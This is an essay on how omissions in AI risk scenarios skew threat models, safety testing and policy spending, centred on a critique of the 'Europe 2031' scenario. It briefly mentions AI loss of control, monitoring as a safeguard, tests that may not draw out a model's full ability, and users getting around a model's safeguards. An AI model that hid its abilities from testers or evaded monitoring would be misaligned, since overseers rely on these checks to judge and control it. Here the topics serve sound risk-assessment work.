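Some findings are unsafe to publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that people who test models report the important areas they knowingly did not examine. It also suggests that testers may hold back results to avoid giving attackers ideas. The two aims can conflict, because a company that admits it never tested its model's knowledge of a certain toxin has told attackers where to try. But Critch and Krueger warn that researchers will find it harder to work together on safety if they come to see the subject as too dangerous to discuss. One compromise is to publish the general category and let an independent reviewer examine the full version in confidence.

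### Good reasons for leaving something out

The strongest justification for leaving an item out is a bounding analysis showing that it would not change the decision. The scenario can then omit the item and include the pessimistic estimate in a sentence.

Authors can also omit an item if the scenario already includes its effects through something else. A story in which voters force a government to regulate AI may not need a separate account of each protest. Authors can also omit an item to keep the scenario short, provided they name it and point to a work that covers it. This reason is less convincing if the item interacts with the main plot, because the other work will not include that plot.

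If a danger is hard to measure, authors can justifiably leave out a precise number, but they can still describe the danger and give a range. Other scenarios leaving an item out is hardly a reason to omit it. Many climate modellers assumed continued growth, for example, but their agreement did not justify the assumption.

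## How omissions reach policy and spending

An omission from a scenario does harm only when someone acts on the scenario, usually after it has passed through several groups. Planners turn the scenario into a threat model, a list of the harms they want to prevent and the ways each could happen. Testers write tests for the items on that list. Companies and regulators base safeguards and rules on the test results, and finance departments pay for what these require.

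Similarly, Britain's risk assessment left out a coronavirus pandemic, its pandemic strategy then covered only influenza, and the planning led to eight beds in England's new treatment centres. Whoever approved the number of beds probably never saw the omission in the assessment.

Omissions also tend to perpetuate themselves. Testing adds to the evidence on listed risks every year, while untested risks still look speculative at the next review. Cohere excluded several risks from its framework because the research on them was immature, and that research will stay immature without funding.

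Some safeguards work even against dangers that nobody listed. A company that monitors its models closely and can withdraw them quickly has some protection from surprises. But people can also identify a danger and later drop it from their plans, as British officials did after rehearsing a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice.

### Testing only for what someone has thought of

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in their 2024 paper *Declare and Justify* that a company can test only for dangers somebody has already thought of. Relying on a reassuring test result means assuming that the company's threat models cover every serious way the AI could cause harm, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones, and that the testers got the AI to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think companies can't yet justify many of these assumptions. They want companies to state them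 openly, and regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument fits what has happened since. SaferAI's auditors assessed twelve company frameworks and found almost no commitment to search for new kinds of risk. In the 2026 break-ins, the harm came from the tests themselves. Anthropic now has to explain in each risk report how it chose which threats to assess. This is close to the declaration that Barnett and Thiergart ask for, but without the requirement to stop.

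The argument is weaker for testing without a checklist, because people who explore a model freely may stumble on a danger that nobody listed, and staff can search the model's records for odd behaviour. But someone still has to recognise the behaviour as dangerous, and it may not trigger any safeguard if the company has set no threshold for it.

### When an omission reverses a ranking

Omissions can misdirect spending even if everyone calculates correctly. In the earlier invented example, an AI catastrophe could come from loss of control, misuse or war, and monitoring already prevents half of the losses of control. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. Safety research would halve the remaining risk of losing control, and screening users would halve the risk of misuse. The table shows by how many percentage points each measure appears to reduce the total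 risk.

| What the analyst leaves out | Safety research | User screening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Monitoring | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| The misuse pathway | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0 |

Screening is the better choice when everything is included. An analyst who leaves out misuse will conclude that screening achieves nothing and recommend the research. The government then faces a risk of 6.6%, when screening would have brought it to 5.4% for the same money.

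A more accurate estimate of total risk doesn't guarantee a better budget. Leaving out monitoring as well brings the estimate closer to the truth, as the earlier calculation showed, but it also makes the research seem to do twice as much good as it does, so the spending decision looks even safer than it is.

To avoid the mistake, the analyst only needs to know whether the probability of misuse is above or below 1.5%. If the other numbers stay the same, the two measures are equally good at 1.5%, and screening is better above that. But if misuse isn't on the list, nobody will ask how likely it is.

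### A story with a shopping list

*Europe 2031* shows how a scenario moves towards policy, because it was published with recommendations. It follows Caroline Dubois, a trade official in Brussels, and her friend Christian Vogt, who runs an AI company in San Francisco. The events up to June 2026 are real, apart from the characters' lives.

In the fictional part, European leaders promise home-grown AI and require critical public services to use only European software by 2032. In 2027 a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is very good at hacking. Criminals use it to lock up the computers of hospitals and regional governments, and the organisations that switched early to weaker European products suffer most. The United States and China then restrict open models. In 2029 the United States starts rationing access to the best American AI by country, roughly halving Europe's allocation.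 European firms fall behind, American companies buy struggling car makers to turn their factories over to robots, and the euro comes under pressure. By March 2031 the United States is demanding control of ASML, and Europe has no good options.

The authors' summary on the Europe 2031 website describes Europe's current response as "ten to a hundred times too small" and makes five recommendations:

- Bring tens of gigawatts of AI computing power to Europe, through special zones with fast permits. American companies would help to build it, in return for guaranteed access to the best models and on condition that European law applies to the sites.
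- Form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea.
- Make it easier for firms to reorganise around AI, while giving displaced workers income support and retraining, as Denmark does.
- Build on Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI.
- Offer the public an attractive picture of what AI could do for society.

The data centres are the most expensive item. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world will have 373 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2031. On present plans Europe would host about 17.5 gigawatts, slightly under 5% of the total. The paper calls for 15%.

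Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, calculated in a Substack essay that this target comes to about 55 gigawatts. Running continuously, that would use some 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. She compares it with the roughly 2 gigawatts Europe has today, which makes the recommendation look somewhat larger than it is, because the authors expect Europe to reach 17.5 gigawatts anyway. Their proposal would add about 38 gigawatts, or some 330 terawatt-hours a year, which is still an enormous amount for a continent short of grid connections.

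### One danger and one group of remedies

Critics object that *Europe 2031* presents one danger, dependence on foreign AI, and one group of remedies, focused on data centres. The story omits or soon drops several possibilities that would weaken the case for those remedies.

| Possibility | What happens to it in the story | How it would affect the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models stay close to the best ones | The US and China restrict them in 2027 | Europe could run good models without American permission |
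| Models become interchangeable and cheap | It does not arise | Guaranteed access to the best model would be worth much less |
| Investment in AI collapses | Only Caroline's mistaken colleagues expect it | Europe could be left with data centres it does not need |
| Countries agree to slow AI down | Caroline dismisses it in the epilogue | A coalition might bargain for limits before it bargained for access |
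| Europe uses its existing bargaining power | EU countries fail to agree on using ASML | Unity might achieve more than new buildings |

The spread of capable models is probably the most important of these. Open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones on most measurements made in 2026. If they stay that close, a country that loses access to American AI will have a tolerable substitute, and the rationing of 2029 would be more a nuisance than a disaster. Kaltheuner argues that this is why the scenario depends on the ban on open models. She doubts that China would give up one of its best ways to spread its technology abroad, and a ban would not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

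In the scenario, both governments have a reason for the ban, since open models have helped criminals do serious damage. Maximilian Negele, who worked on the scenario, also said in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) that China had already begun to restrict some open models. But the White House's framework explicitly leaves released open models alone. A ban is possible, but the evidence is too mixed for Europe to plan as if it were certain.

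A global slowdown gets less attention. In 2034, an AI interviewer asks Caroline whether she ever considered slowing AI development. She replies that she would have done it, but Europe couldn't because it had nothing to bargain with. With enough leverage, she says, it might have forced the United States and China to slow down or at least to talk. This would be a reason to work on an agreement as well as on data centres. The recommendations include one sentence on the idea, according to which mediating between the two powers "could turn out to be" the coalition's most important role.

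Europe's bargaining power appears in the story but always fails. In 2029 the EU considers restricting ASML's sales and services to American chip factories, but the vote falls short because several countries fear Washington. By 2031 the United States has stockpiled enough machines and know-how to do without ASML for a while. These setbacks are plausible, but Europe also has a large, rich market that AI companies want to sell to. This hardly counts in the story, because computing power is so scarce that the companies can easily sell elsewhere. *Europe 2031* shares with *AI 2027* the assumption of a race between two states, which makes this kind of leverage easy to overlook.

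Kaltheuner also finds that the scenario leaves out one of the two mistakes Europe could make. Europe could ignore a real danger, or it could commit itself to fighting one that never materialises. The scenario describes the first mistake in painful detail but omits the second, in which Europe has spent billions, weakened its labour laws and become more dependent on American cloud companies, all for access that turned out to be cheap. Readers who see only the consequences of ignoring the danger will naturally prefer to act against it.

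She also lists five assumptions on which the recommendations depend:

1. AI changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but within years.
2. The best models keep a real and lasting lead.
3. Their owners make a great deal of money from them.
4. Countries that use the best models gain more than they pay for them.
5. Europe can compete in robotics.

If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. But as with Carlsmith's chain, the result depends on how someone divides the argument, and some of the recommendations would still be useful if one of the assumptions were false.

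### What the authors say in reply

Europe 2031 (2026) says in its FAQ that there is "a serious chance" of AI going badly wrong, even to the point of human extinction. Its stated reason for leaving such dangers in the background is that Europe needs leverage first. Negele gave another reason in the debate that Jahangir hosted. He would have liked to include biological weapons, loss of control, and the danger that a few rich people end up owning all the AI, but the story worked better with fewer strands. He also agreed with Kaltheuner that governments should prepare for other scenarios.

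He had a good answer on falling prices. If models became interchangeable, computing power would determine how many of them a country could run and how intensively. Kaltheuner accepted that most of the profit might then lie in computing power, but pointed out that American companies would own much of what Europe had built. Both could be right, because Europe would benefit from having the machines nearby while paying rent to their owners.

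*Europe 2031* treats American ownership of data centres as a compromise. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, co-author Daan Juijn says that ideally all the data centres would belong to European firms and run on sustainable power. He thinks Europe should assume that, by default, it has already lost the competition to build the leading language models.

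It is harder to say whether data centres on European soil would protect Europe's access. Negele reasons that a government with physical access to them could, in theory, shut them down, so Washington would hesitate to cut Europe off. Kaltheuner compares this with the belief that trade in Russian energy would prevent a conflict with Russia because a conflict would make no economic sense. She adds that the story refutes the idea, since the United States rations access anyway. That goes too far, because in the story Europe never builds the data centres and has little to threaten with when the rationing comes. The story doesn't show whether the remedy would work, since the authors did not write a version in which Europe has the data centres and Washington tries to restrict its access.

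Safety researchers have another objection. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that Europe should not copy the American approach of huge, autonomous models "because of the safety consequences". On the forecast's assumptions, however, Europe would only be changing where computers are located. Chip factories already produce as much as they can, so the forecast treats the world's total computing capacity as fixed and takes most of Europe's extra share from the United States. In ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained*, co-author Alex Petropoulos asks how many data centres should be in America if the world will build only so many each year.

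This answer conflicts with another part of their case. In the epilogue, Caroline explains that Europe could have attracted American companies by offering speed, because opening a data centre a month earlier was worth billions to them. If Europe's fast permits let companies use their chips sooner, AI would advance sooner, even with the same number of chips in the world.

### Attention and changed policy

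Jahangir calls *Europe 2031* "very, very viral" and says it set off an immediate debate in Brussels. Within days of the scenario's publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict non-American users' access to its most advanced models, and many readers took this as it coming true three years early.

The order supports the scenario's claim that Washington can and will restrict access. But Negele thinks it was caused by a quarrel between the government and Anthropic and a real worry that people could get around the model's safeguards, whereas in the scenario the main reason is a shortage of computing power. The order also provides little evidence on whether losing the best models would ruin an economy, which is the claim that justifies the cost of the data centres. It gives Kaltheuner some support too, since a government that can act so suddenly might not honour a guarantee.

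The best evidence that the scenario influenced policymakers comes from Kaltheuner, who attended many closed-door meetings after it appeared. She writes that within weeks the question had changed from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could secure access to the best American models at any cost. She opposes the recommendations, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate their success, but nobody outside the meetings can check her account. She also suspects that the agreement is shallow, because after nearly every meeting someone quietly gave her their card and asked to understand the subject better. Nicolás Casares, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, was not fully convinced. According to ARY News, he said that parts of the story could happen but that its authors were raising the alarm a little to get attention.

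None of this shows that a law or budget changed. The EU's plan for special data-centre zones, for example, came before *Europe 2031*. The EU had announced its technology package by 3 June 2026, and *Europe 2031* describes the package, including the zones, in the part of its story that recounts real events. It considers the package far too small. A later change in the direction the scenario favours would be a clear sign of influence. The package aims to attract €200 billion of private money for AI data centres by 2036. If the Commission raised that target and its papers cited the scenario, or if drafts from before and after June differed on guaranteed access to American models, there would be good reason to think that the scenario had influenced spending.

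### Policies that work in several futures

Using more than one scenario helps protect against omissions in any one of them. In robust decision-making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, analysts test a proposed policy in many different futures instead of first agreeing on the most likely one. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, then adjust it and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in almost all of the futures, even if another would do better in any one of them.

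CFG used a simpler version for Europe. Its evaluators judged how more than forty policies would perform in CFG's five scenarios, and how urgent, difficult and politically feasible each policy was. They then voted for their ten favourites. They flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three of them saw serious risks in a particular scenario. Twenty policies remained, and special zones for data centres are among the six most urgent.

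This partly supports *Europe 2031*, since the zones appear useful in futures very different from the one in the story. But CFG's list also includes a secure data centre under European control and research to make open models safer, which would reduce the pressure to ban them. CFG warns governments against picking single items from the list because many depend on one another, so a government that built only the zones could not cite the whole exercise as support.

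An invented example shows how the method works and how it can fail. Europe can spend a fixed budget on American-run data centres, spend it on open models that European firms can adapt, or split it equally between the two. Scores run from 0 to 10, and any score below 4 is unacceptable.

| Future | Data centres | Open models | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models are decisive and Washington rations them | 9 | 1 | 5 |
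| Models become interchangeable | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Investment collapses | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Protests stop construction | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Someone who had read only *Europe 2031* would look at the first row and choose the data centres. With the first three rows, the equal split is the only option acceptable in every future, so analysts would call it robust. If they had all forgotten the fourth row, they would not discover that the split fails there, and they would have no reason to look for the new policy they need. Dividing the money differently wouldn't help, because the data centres need at least 37.5% of the budget to make the first future acceptable but can have no more than a third of it in the fourth.

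CFG's own set may have a weakness of this kind. Public backlash is one of the parameters the team dropped, and it could determine whether fast permits for giant data centres survive an election. The evaluators judged political feasibility separately, which may have captured some of this, but a single rating can't show which futures would have the strongest opposition.

More scenarios help only if they differ in the assumptions that matter. The computing forecast for *Europe 2031* starts from projections by the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, so when the two scenarios agree that computing power is important, a minister who reads both is not getting two independent opinions.

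### The value of a vivid story

An incomplete story might get a government to act when a complete report that nobody reads would not. Negele said he and his colleagues had tried writing papers and explaining the problem to policymakers, but "somehow nothing stuck", so they decided they needed something viral. Even Kaltheuner thinks all policy papers should be written as engagingly as *Europe 2031*.

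The example of the two measures shows roughly when this argument holds. Suppose a complete analysis leads to user screening, which cuts the risk by 1.9 points, while a gripping story that leaves out misuse leads to safety research, which cuts it by 0.7. The story does more good on average if it is more than about 2.7 times as likely to make the government act. It could easily meet that condition, since many official reports have no effect at all.

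The calculation assumes that the measure in the story does some good and doesn't use up money that would have gone to a better measure. Safety research does some good in the example. Tens of gigawatts of data centres might not, if Kaltheuner is right that they would deepen Europe's dependence. They would also take up electricity, land and political goodwill for many years. If the money turns out to have been wasted, people may be less willing to listen to the next warning.

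A vivid story is a much better reason to start work than to choose its most expensive remedy. After reading *Europe 2031*, a government could hire people who understand AI, or find out which hospitals and power companies rely on a single American model. Both steps cost little and would be useful whether the best models pull further ahead or become interchangeable. Negele says he has urged policymakers to make contingency plans for unlikely scenarios, including ones other than his own.
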